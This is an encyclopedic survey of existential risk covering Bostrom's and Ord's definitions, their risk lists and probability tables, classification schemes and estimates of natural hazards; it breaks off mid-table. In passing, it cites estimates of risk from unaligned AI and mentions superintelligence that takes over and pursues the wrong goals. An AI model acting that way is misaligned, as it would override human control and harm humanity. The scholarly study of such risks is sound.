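# Existential risks from AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and unknown causes

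## What an existential risk is, and what Ord's list contains

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Human extinction is the clearest example. A collapse of civilization from which the survivors never recovered would also count, as would a worldwide dystopia that nobody could ever end. Since the 1990s, several authors have listed events that could cause an existential catastrophe. The best-known list is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6 and attributes nearly all of that risk to human activity.

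### Extinction, collapse and recovery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the category its name. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. On a larger scale, a country can recover from a recession, but genocide can end a people. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines it more briefly as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Later writers often use Ord's wording, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) does.

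Global catastrophic risk is a wider and vaguer term. In their research review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) find no single precise definition of it. Writers generally use it for events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Global catastrophes therefore include all existential catastrophes and many that would not be existential.

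Suppose a war or a plague killed 99% of the people now alive, leaving about 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. If their descendants rebuilt farming, cities and science over the next thousand years, this would be by far the worst disaster in history but not an existential catastrophe. It would be one if they never rebuilt, even though humanity survived. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as recoverable, but adds that calling such things endurable does not make them acceptable.

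Whether survivors would recover is an open question. In 2002 Bostrom worried that they might find the easily mined coal, oil and ores already gone, though surviving records of past technology would help them. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) treats recovery as the natural expectation even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail. Ord also leans towards recovery, noting that isolated peoples have established civilization independently at least seven times and that it is easier to reforge iron from old railings than to smelt it from ore. If this is right, most disasters that kill most people would not be existential catastrophes, which is one reason Ord's list gives nuclear war a lower figure than many readers expect.

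The usual argument for drawing the line at recovery comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom used this reasoning to make a rough estimate of the number of future lives. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, the number of lives still to come is 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10², or 10¹⁶. The 99% war would kill about eight billion people, and the war that kills everyone would also prevent those 10¹⁶ future lives.

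That argument depends on the moral premise that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person will exist anyway. Bostrom adopts this premise as a simplification and doesn't defend it. Someone who rejects it may well find the last 1% less important than the first 99%. They can still use the definition, at least for extinction, because they can ask how likely humanity is to lose its future without deciding what that future is worth. Dystopia is harder, because judging that a lasting world order has destroyed humanity's potential requires a view of what would have been desirable.

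The definition also affects the date given to a catastrophe. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord dates it to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before the deaths. If warming passed a point of no return in 2090 and civilization collapsed for good in 2300, Ord would count the catastrophe in this century, because that was the last time anyone could have prevented it.

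### What the probabilities mean

The probabilities in this field are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as numbers, because there have been no existential catastrophes from which to calculate an annual rate. Bostrom uses the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that is empty but, as far as a person outside can tell, might contain a hungry lion. That person has good reason to keep out, and in that sense the cave is unsafe.

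Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the first atomic test, in 1945. Some of the scientists who built the bomb had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere in a runaway reaction. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the decision to go ahead had to rest on what was known at the time, which left some probability of disaster.

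A risk can therefore shrink or grow while the danger itself stays the same. Astronomers who plot an asteroid's path and find that it will miss the Earth lower the risk without moving the asteroid. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, as Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, and from then on a reasonable person had to take seriously a hazard that had existed as long as the Earth.

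The credence of one philosopher writing a book differs somewhat from that of an ideally reasonable observer. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days has a record that others can score, but nobody will build up such a record on human extinction. Betting markets don't help either, because, as Bostrom observes in a footnote, only a fool would bet on extinction when no winner could collect. A figure in one of these lists is therefore about as reliable as the reasoning behind it, and the quality of that reasoning varies a great deal from one risk to the next.

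### The lists before Ord

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie published an early list in his 1996 book *The End of the World*, which covers dangers from deadly diseases to high-energy physics experiments. The publisher describes the book as the first comprehensive survey. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* prints the list, which separates risks that people already recognised from those they often overlooked. The first group contains nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, pollution, disease, the greenhouse effect and damage to the ozone layer. The second contains volcanic eruptions, asteroids, supernovae, disasters from genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers, and "Something-we-know-not-what".

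Leslie's total depended heavily on the "doomsday argument", which was not on the list of dangers. The argument is that we seem to come early in the sequence of all humans, so the sequence probably won't be very long. In *The end is nigh*, a magazine article of the same year as the book, Leslie (1996) began with a risk of about 5% that humanity would die out within five centuries, then raised it to 40% after considering this argument. (The book's figure was about 30%.) Bostrom thinks it a mistake to apply the argument to humanity's actual situation, and a reader who agrees is left with an estimate much closer to 5%. In the Times Higher Education article, Leslie also put a "grey goo" disaster, in which tiny self-copying machines overrun the planet, two or three centuries away, and named full-sized computers as the main threat.

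Bostrom's 2002 list put the causes of sudden extinction in a rough order of probability, starting with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. Someone might release bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves and feed on living matter. Bostrom thought such machines would be considerably easier to build than any defence against them, and hard to regulate because making them wouldn't require rare isotopes or large factories. Nuclear war came second, and third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth, followed by accidents with nanotechnology and "something unforeseen". The last four were physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and comets, and runaway global warming. Bostrom offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion, but was firmer about the total probability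 of existential disaster, and thought it misguided to put it below 25%. That figure has no time limit, so it can't be compared directly with Ord's 1 in 6 for a single century.

The astronomer Martin Rees gave a gloomier figure in *Our Final Century* (2003), though for the collapse of civilization. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates, quotes him as giving our present civilization odds "no better than fifty-fifty" of surviving to the end of the century. A civilization can recover from collapse, so a 50% chance of collapse is compatible with a much smaller chance of existential catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Rees for the worry that science might accidentally cause a disaster or unintentionally speed up environmental destruction.

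In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection by 26 academics. As its title suggests, the book also covered disasters that humanity could survive, and it discussed stable worldwide totalitarianism alongside the familiar physical dangers. In the same year, participants at a conference on the subject estimated the risks of extinction by 2100. Aird lists their median estimates, which were 19% for all causes together and 5% each for nanotechnological weapons and superintelligent AI, the highest for any single cause.

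Bostrom gave nanotechnology a separate entry, but in 2020 Ord included it in "other anthropogenic risks", together with dystopias, hostile aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. AI moved from fourth place in Bostrom's ranking to first in Ord's, and engineered pathogens moved from fifth to joint second. Climate change, which Bostrom had put last, was now level with nuclear war. Ord also gave separate entries to supervolcanoes and exploding stars, which Bostrom had left out as too unlikely. They hardly differ on exploding stars, since Ord puts that risk at 1 in a billion, but Ord rates supervolcanoes a hundred times more dangerous than asteroids and comets.

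The lists agree on much, especially the danger from new technology, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures or discussed them at length.

### Ord's table

Ord's estimates, as Aird records them, give the chance that each cause will bring about an existential catastrophe within 100 years of 2020.

| Cause | Chance in 100 years | As a percentage |
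|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
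| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | about 3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** | **about 17%** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **about 17%** |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by human activity, and "unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. Naturally arising pandemics are in the lower half of the table because human society has changed how diseases start and spread, for example through air travel.

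Ord presents these numbers as his own best guesses and doesn't expect the book's evidence to force anyone to the same figures. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about the risks and describe them only in words, since a reader can't tell whether a "serious" risk means one in a million or one in ten. He intends the numbers to show the right order of magnitude and says each could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI means a range from about 3% to 30%.

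Ord's total of 1 in 6 also assumes that people will respond as the dangers become harder to ignore. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks, his guess would be about 1 in 3. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably take out. The table describes the world as he saw it in about 2019. In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book was published, he noted that about five years of changes had built up, because he had finished the text well before publication.

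Ord's table puts human-made risk at 1 in 6 and natural risk at 1 in 10,000, a ratio of nearly 1,700. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Anthropogenic existential risk*, Ord speaks of "about a thousand times" more anthropogenic risk. Counting natural pandemics among the natural risks would double the natural total but still leave a ratio of more than 800. The gap matters for decisions such as whether to delay superintelligent AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's natural total to estimate that waiting one more year would add only about 0.0001% of natural risk, while reducing AI risk by about 1%. But the two totals rest on very different evidence. Humanity has survived natural hazards for some 2,000 centuries, which limits how large that risk can plausibly be. There is no such record for engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and most of the 1 in 6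 estimate is based on judgement.

The other feature is the entry for unforeseen anthropogenic risks, which Ord puts at 1 in 30. That equals his figure for engineered pandemics, is more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war, and makes up about a fifth of the total. Leslie and Bostrom had both included a catch-all, and Bostrom ranked it above asteroids and natural disease, but neither gave it a probability. The number is harder to defend than any other in the table, because there is no mechanism to study and there are no experts to ask. But leaving the row out would amount to an estimate of zero, and Bostrom had already called it foolish to be confident that we have imagined every significant risk. Any better figure has to come from indirect evidence, such as how often scientists have discovered dangers that nobody had thought of.

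## How the risks are sorted

Ord's table lists probabilities by cause, which groups quite different events together. A nuclear war might kill everyone or leave survivors who never rebuild, and it might begin with a false alarm or a planned attack. Researchers have therefore also sorted the risks by how the catastrophe ends, who or what starts it, and how the damage spreads. Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed these schemes for the UN's disaster-reduction office in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. They found that philosophers tend to sort by outcome, and that sorting by cause or process is more useful to anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe.

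### By outcome

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, whose names were inspired by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, caused by an accident or a deliberate act. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings whom technology has greatly enhanced in mind, body and lifespan. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because a single enhanced mind imposes its wishes on everyone else. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually loses nearly everything we value. His ranking of dangers, from nanotechnology down to runaway warming, covers only bangs. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but gave shrieks a substantial probability.

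By 2013 Bostrom had replaced all four classes. The new ones depend on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Human extinction means dying out before that point. Permanent stagnation means surviving without ever reaching it. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but irreparably wastes most of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them.

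Bostrom calls the second scheme an improvement but doesn't say what was wrong with the first. Comparing the two suggests some answers. The definition of a bang combined an outcome, a speed and a cause. Bostrom listed asteroid impacts as bangs, although an asteroid impact isn't really an accident or a deliberate act in the usual sense, and a human species that dwindled to extinction over thousands of years had no obvious class. Whimpers had a similar problem. Bostrom included conquest by hostile aliens only because a civilization spread across many stars would take a long time to destroy, and he also included a wasteful race to colonise space, which has a very different cause. In the 2013 scheme, the alien attack is a subsequent ruination, because nothing was wrong until the aliens came, while the wasteful race is a flawed realization, because humanity reached maturity too divided to prevent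 it.

The new scheme also put more emphasis on futures in which humanity survives. Bostrom complained that most discussion had dealt only with extinction, and he split permanent stagnation into unrecovered collapse, a plateau below maturity, and endless cycles of collapse and recovery. He found the cycles hard to believe because they require a cause that is strong enough to bring down civilization every time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur however much each new civilization learns from the last.

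Ord's scheme in *The Precipice* is simpler. It divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, and a reader can apply these categories without deciding what the highest feasible level of technology would be. The table shows where five endings fall in each scheme.

| How it ends | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden disaster kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
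| Survivors never rebuild civilization | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A world government stops technical progress for good | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia, if life under it is bad enough |
| An intolerant regime controls mature technology for ever | Shriek | Flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Aliens wipe out a civilization spread across many stars | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Extinction |

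One cause can lead to several outcomes, so none of these schemes works as a list of dangers. In 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence twice, as a "bang" if it kills everyone and as a "shriek" if it takes over and pursues the wrong goals. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI also covers more than one outcome, and the table of probabilities doesn't divide it among them.

### By origin

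The division between natural and anthropogenic risk matters most for the estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that natural threats are extremely unlikely to cause extinction, and that the uncertainty about anthropogenic threats is far greater. But anthropogenic risk ranges from a technician's carelessness to the world's use of coal. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide it further by how many people it takes to create the risk and by what those people know and want.

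| | Nobody foresees the harm | People foresee the harm but don't intend it | People intend the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A few people** | Unseen risk, such as a new kind of physics experiment | Accident risk, such as an engineered germ escaping from a laboratory | Malicious risk, such as terrorists releasing one |
| **Many people** | Latent risk, such as burning coal before anyone knew it warmed the climate | Commons risk, such as burning it afterwards | Conflict risk, such as war |

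The classification puts the line between "few" and "many" somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million people. The line is blurred, but most plausible dangers fall well to one side of it. Latent and commons risks are side effects of things people do for other reasons. Asbestos was a latent risk on a smaller scale, because builders used it widely for years before anyone realised that it damaged health.

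These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Safety rules and fail-safe designs help against accidents but do little against a terrorist, who will ignore the rules and may defeat the design. Commons risks call for agreements between governments, because each country gains by leaving the sacrifice to others. Malicious risks grow as destructive technology gets cheaper, since any large population contains a few people who would use it. Bostrom later developed this idea into his "vulnerable world hypothesis".

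The source of a risk can be hard to identify, as natural disease shows. A virus that passes from a bat to a farmer has a natural origin, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count such a pandemic as a natural risk. But a new disease that might once have died out in a few villages can now reach every continent by air within days. In 2002 Bostrom kept the label "naturally occurring disease" but said that travel, the food trade and city life had raised the danger. Ord put such pandemics in the anthropogenic half of his table. All three accept much the same facts but disagree over whether to classify a risk by what starts it or by what makes it so large.

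As technology improves, asteroids will raise the same difficulty. If governments could deflect an asteroid and failed to, the disaster would be partly a human failure, even though the asteroid was natural. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, and say that a full explanation of any natural catastrophe has to include why people didn't prevent it.

Accidents and intentional acts are also hard to separate. A war that begins with a faulty radar reading is an accident, but the governments involved chose to keep missiles ready to launch on a warning. Bostrom points out that a state can even gain by deliberately risking a war it doesn't intend. If it makes its own weapons somewhat unsafe, an opponent has more reason to back down because events might slip out of control.

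### By mechanism

Most bad events never come close to killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain this by three layers of defence. The first is prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting. The second is response, which stops it from becoming global. The third is resilience, which keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, because some people live on remote islands, serve in submarines or have several years of food in store. A risk has to get through all three, so its probability of causing extinction is a product:

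p = c × g × e

The chance of extinction, p, is c × g × e, where c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it becomes global if it happens, and e is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global. If a type of pandemic had a c of 20%, a g of 10% and an e of 0.5% (invented figures), p would be 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Either cutting c to 10% or cutting e to 0.25% would halve p, though the first cut is forty times as large in percentage points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a given sum could halve each factor. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and almost nothing will lower it, so they would spend on deflection and food supplies. Where all three layers of defence have a fair chance of working, they would fund each one, because the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out.

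They also classify risks by how each gets through the second and third layers. A risk may be "large" from the start, like an asteroid. It may scale by "leverage", as when a few people with launch authority start a nuclear war, or by "cascading" from case to case, like an epidemic. To kill everyone, it might be everywhere at once, travel with people, or involve something that deliberately hunts them down. It might also destroy the environment people need, or some ability without which they would eventually die out.

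The formula treats the layers separately, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that they interact in practice. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment. Resilience, the third layer, also varies by disaster. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world could best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and several other disasters, found nowhere that is resilient to all of them. Australia did best overall, but it would still depend on continued trade and cooperation. Isolation and self-sufficiency help in many of the scenarios but can conflict with other sources of resilience.

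Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, also break each scenario into three parts, but to identify which "critical system" fails, how the failure spreads round the world, and why nobody prevented or contained it. A critical system is anything whose disturbance beyond some limit could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form, from the cells of the body to the food supply. When they sorted eight scenarios this way, they found that asteroid impacts, supereruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation, so a way of producing food without much sun would help against all three. A list organised by cause tends to hide this shared mechanism, because astronomers, geologists and arms-control experts work on the three dangers separately. Avin and colleagues add that a measure that helps against several risks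 isn't automatically the best one to fund, since cost and probability also matter.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that first appeared as a paper in 2018, borrow their scheme from the study of ordinary disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and building them on a fault line creates the exposure. Liu and colleagues object that Bostrom's categories separate existential risks from smaller ones but do little to distinguish one existential risk from another. They also think the field has focused too much on spectacular hazards. A fragile civilization might fall to a series of minor shocks, none of which anyone would list as an existential risk. This is the "boring apocalypse" of their title. They sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them: some are part of being human,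 while others come from failing to act, acting carelessly or making a deliberate choice, such as launch-on-warning.

This is a useful correction, but the equation is less precise than it looks. Liu and colleagues give no units for any of the terms, and they classify their examples inconsistently. They list AI as a vulnerability in one table and an exposure in another, and they count shared infrastructure such as the internet as an exposure after listing flaws in computer chips and power grids as vulnerabilities. Sundaram and Mani leave exposure out when they summarise the equation. The equation has influenced research through its underlying idea rather than through calculation. Sundaram and Mani credit it with prompting research on volcanoes near shipping lanes and undersea cables, where a moderate eruption might do worldwide damage.

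### One laboratory accident in each kind of scheme

Suppose a technician in a laboratory that modifies viruses tears a glove and catches one of the viruses. She feels well for ten days and spends them at a conference abroad. By the time doctors notice a new disease, travellers have carried it to forty countries.

Bostrom's and Ord's classes can't place an engineered pandemic until its outcome is known. If the disease kills a third of humanity and the rest recover, it is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If it kills everyone, it is an extinction, and if the survivors never rebuild, it is an unrecoverable collapse. Frightened governments could also respond with surveillance so thorough that nobody can ever remove it. Bostrom warns that a state able to watch everyone in order to stop dangerous technology could itself bring about permanent stagnation or a flawed realization. Sorting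 by outcome brings this possibility into view, but it doesn't help someone running a laboratory.

Sorting risks by origin can help identify ways to prevent them. If a technician accidentally released a modified virus from a laboratory, this would be an accident risk in the scheme of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, because a few people caused it, knew that it could happen and didn't want it to. Preventing such accidents could involve better training, safer equipment and considering whether the experiment is worth doing. But the label depends on details that may never become known. If the technician had released the virus on purpose, the risk would have been malicious, though the disease would have spread in the same way. If the virus had come from a wild animal and not been modified, some people, including Avin and colleagues, would call the result a natural pandemic. Their main table has a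 single entry for natural pandemics, which they later explain includes accidental releases from laboratories.

Schemes that sort risks by mechanism classify an engineered virus by how it spreads after its release. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it a cascading risk, so an early response is far more effective than a late one. If cases double every three days, a delay of thirty days multiplies them by about a thousand. In the last phase, they class it as a "vector" risk, one that people carry with them. A terrible pandemic is much more likely than one that leaves no survivors, because to cause extinction the virus would have to reach isolated peoples, submarine crews and anyone in a sealed shelter.

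Avin and colleagues would trace the failures back through several levels: the technician's skill or sense of danger, the laboratory's staffing and incentives, and the weak international monitoring that let a poorly run laboratory stay open. They would also note that the virus attacks human bodies directly but spreads through airports. Their framework stops at the death of a large part of the population, so it doesn't distinguish a pandemic that kills most people from one that kills everyone. Liu and colleagues would pay more attention to the society that the virus enters. They list travel networks, greetings that involve touch and distrust of the authorities as vulnerabilities, all of which existed before the glove tore. But almost any feature of modern life can count as a vulnerability in their approach, which makes it hard to know what to fix first.

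### The values in the definitions

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024, first circulated in 2021) argues that the outcome schemes aren't neutral. Cremer and Kemp trace the field's founding definitions to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the beliefs that people should use technology to outgrow their present biology, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that the far future matters more than anything else. Under this approach, an existential catastrophe is the loss of a very large amount of value. Most people don't hold these beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp think it is undemocratic to build them into the central term of a field concerned with all of humanity.

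The objection is strongest against permanent stagnation. If a billion people lived good lives on Earth for a billion years with roughly today's technology, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2013 definition, because humanity would never have reached technological maturity. Yet that world would contain the 10¹⁶ lives he counted when he explained why extinction would be so bad. He also suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be a catastrophe. Many people would find both judgements strange.

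Bostrom concedes part of the point. He describes flawed realization and subsequent ruination as normative classes, since nobody can apply them without a view of what is valuable, but he calls extinction and stagnation purely descriptive. An observer could in principle check whether a civilization had reached technological maturity without any moral theory, but that doesn't settle whether failing to reach it is a catastrophe. Bostrom's main reason for thinking it is a catastrophe is that mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and happy lives, which again relies on the belief that more total well-being is better. Another reason, which needs less theory, is that people who never leave the Earth will die when the sun grows too hot.

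*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of Schuster and Woods's book *Calamity Theory*, also criticizes the definition. Bostrom's scheme classes genocide as a local disaster because the rest of humanity survives it, and he describes even the worst past catastrophes as ripples from the perspective of the whole species. Schuster and Woods find this callous. They also argue that it is mistaken, because people who commit genocide are trying to permanently change what humanity consists of. The scheme doesn't rank wrongs, though, and someone can think genocide among the worst of crimes and still want a separate word for the end of everyone. But the word also helps to decide what gets studied. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that concerned existential risk. The source of the money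 is relevant to the complaint that a few people's values have set the agenda, though it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

The usual reply is that people don't need to be utilitarians to want to prevent extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 study of public attitudes, describes the view that extinction would be bad mainly because everyone now alive would die, which requires no opinion about future people. Bostrom lists other reasons. The philosopher Robert Adams thought that we owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project, which includes science, the arts and the hope for a more just society. Other people feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them, or believe that God would not want his creation destroyed. The philosopher James Lenman, however, has argued that it makes little difference when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon,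 although his view still allows objections to extinction this century.

The reply works well for extinction and fairly well for collapse, which would involve enormous suffering on any account, but it is much less convincing for a comfortable plateau. One solution is to drop the contested part of the definition. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues confine their classification to extinction. Sundaram and Mani, in their review, define existential risks as those that could cause extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse of society, without mentioning potential or maturity. This narrower definition covers most of the danger from nuclear war and pandemics, but it leaves out a permanent worldwide tyranny, which many people who reject Bostrom's views about posthumanity would still call a catastrophe.

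## Asteroids, eruptions and what 200,000 years of survival show

Researchers estimate natural risk in two ways. One is to estimate how often each known hazard occurs and how likely it is to kill everyone. This helps explain how the dangers work but misses undiscovered ones. The other is to infer the risk from how long humanity has already survived, regardless of the causes. This includes undiscovered hazards and is the main support for Ord's estimate of total natural risk, 1 in 10,000 a century.

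### How often the known hazards occur

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects published estimates of how often potentially catastrophic natural events happen.

| Event | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Impact of an asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Supereruption (at least 1,000 cubic km of material), 2004 estimate | 1.1 million years |
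| Supereruption, 2018 estimate | 17,000 years |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |
| Vacuum collapse | More than 1 billion years |

Flood basalts are vast eruptions of lava that last hundreds of thousands of years. Gamma-ray bursts are beams of radiation from a rare kind of exploding star or from the collision of two neutron stars. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical event in which empty space falls to a lower energy state, starting an explosion that spreads at the speed of light.

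Astronomers can improve on the long-run average for asteroids because they can track individual objects. One impact every 500,000 years means a 1 in 5,000 chance in an average century. In 1998, when the US Congress ordered NASA to look for asteroids more than a kilometre across, astronomers knew of about 200, or some 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives 874 discovered and about 50 still to find. None of the known asteroids is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. If the missing 5% are no more dangerous than the rest, the chance of an impact this century is about 5% of 1 in 5,000, or roughly 1 in 90,000. This is close to Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins.

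Smaller asteroids are much less well charted. NASA had found 11,373 more than 140 metres across and thought another 14,000 remained to be found. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should raise the known share of these objects from about 40% to 70%, according to *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids*. By mid-November 2026 ESA, the European Space Agency, had counted 43,112 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes and could not rule out an impact by 2,215 of them. Most of those are very small, and the chances are usually tiny. 2026 MT1, one of the more worrying additions of 2026, has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting the Earth in 2052 or 2102, according to ESA's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026). An asteroid a few hundred metres across could devastate a region but would not come close to killing everyone.

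The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of an impact that large is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. He put the chance at least a hundred times lower for this century, because astronomers believe they have found all four asteroids of that size near the Earth. Comets of that size are about as likely to hit the Earth as asteroids are, but they are more of a problem because they arrive from the outer solar system, often at higher speed, and are harder to see coming. In 2022 NASA nudged a small asteroid off course by crashing a spacecraft into it, but no method proposed so far would work on an object large enough to cause extinction.

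Most victims of a ten-kilometre asteroid would starve, because its dust would block the sun and cool the planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote an estimate that impacts large enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. Some researchers think groups of people would survive even an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Supereruptions cool the planet in a similar way, but nobody knows how many people one would kill. Ord puts the chance of a supereruption at about 1 in 200 a century and the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 1 in 10,000, which implies that only about one supereruption in fifty would be existential. No data set yields that fraction. Ord keeps it low because people have lived through such eruptions before. If the 2018 estimate in the table is right, there have been about a dozen since *Homo sapiens* appeared.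 ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists also doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone. Flood basalts probably played a large part in three of the five biggest mass extinctions, but they are very rare, and each lasts about as long as our species has existed.

An exploding star would be dangerous only within about 30 light years, and none of the thousand or so stars in that range looks close to exploding. Radiation from such an explosion would damage the ozone layer and expose the ground to more ultraviolet light. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, calls this the one natural hazard that present-day civilization has no hope of surviving. Ord is less sure, because people could shelter indoors and farm in protective suits. The disagreement hardly affects the total risk, because a dangerous explosion happens only once in a hundred million years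 or more.

The direct method therefore multiplies a fairly good estimate of how often a hazard occurs by a rough guess about survival. It also assigns zero probability to undiscovered hazards.

### The survival bound

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues an argument based on this fact. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of ending humanity in each century, its chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. At 0.1% a century the chance would be about 14%, and at 0.01% about 82%. Survival so far is therefore overwhelming evidence against a natural risk of 1% a century, weak evidence against 0.1%, and hardly any evidence against 0.01%. We can't use it to determine whether the risk per century is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

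Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the argument exact. They assume a constant extinction rate, μ, which is the probability per year that the species dies out. If T is the total lifetime of the species, the chance that it lasts at least t years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

We know t but not μ. With t fixed at 200,000 years, the formula gives the "likelihood" of each possible value of μ, meaning the chance that humanity would have survived this long if that were the true rate. High rates have very low likelihoods. To get an upper bound, the researchers choose a likelihood so low that they are willing to dismiss any rate that produces it. Their most cautious choice is one in a million:

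e^(−200,000μ) = 10⁻⁶

μ = ln(10⁶) ÷ 200,000 = 13.8 ÷ 200,000 = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵

This is an extinction risk of about 1 in 14,000 a year. A less cautious choice of one in ten replaces 13.8 with 2.3 and lowers the bound to 1 in 87,000 a year. A longer record of survival also lowers the bound. The 200,000 years come from fossils of modern humans in Ethiopia, but a fossil from Morocco is about 315,000 years old, and the genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years.

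| Record of survival | Likelihood | Bound per year | Bound per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.69% (1 in 145) |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.12% (1 in 870) |
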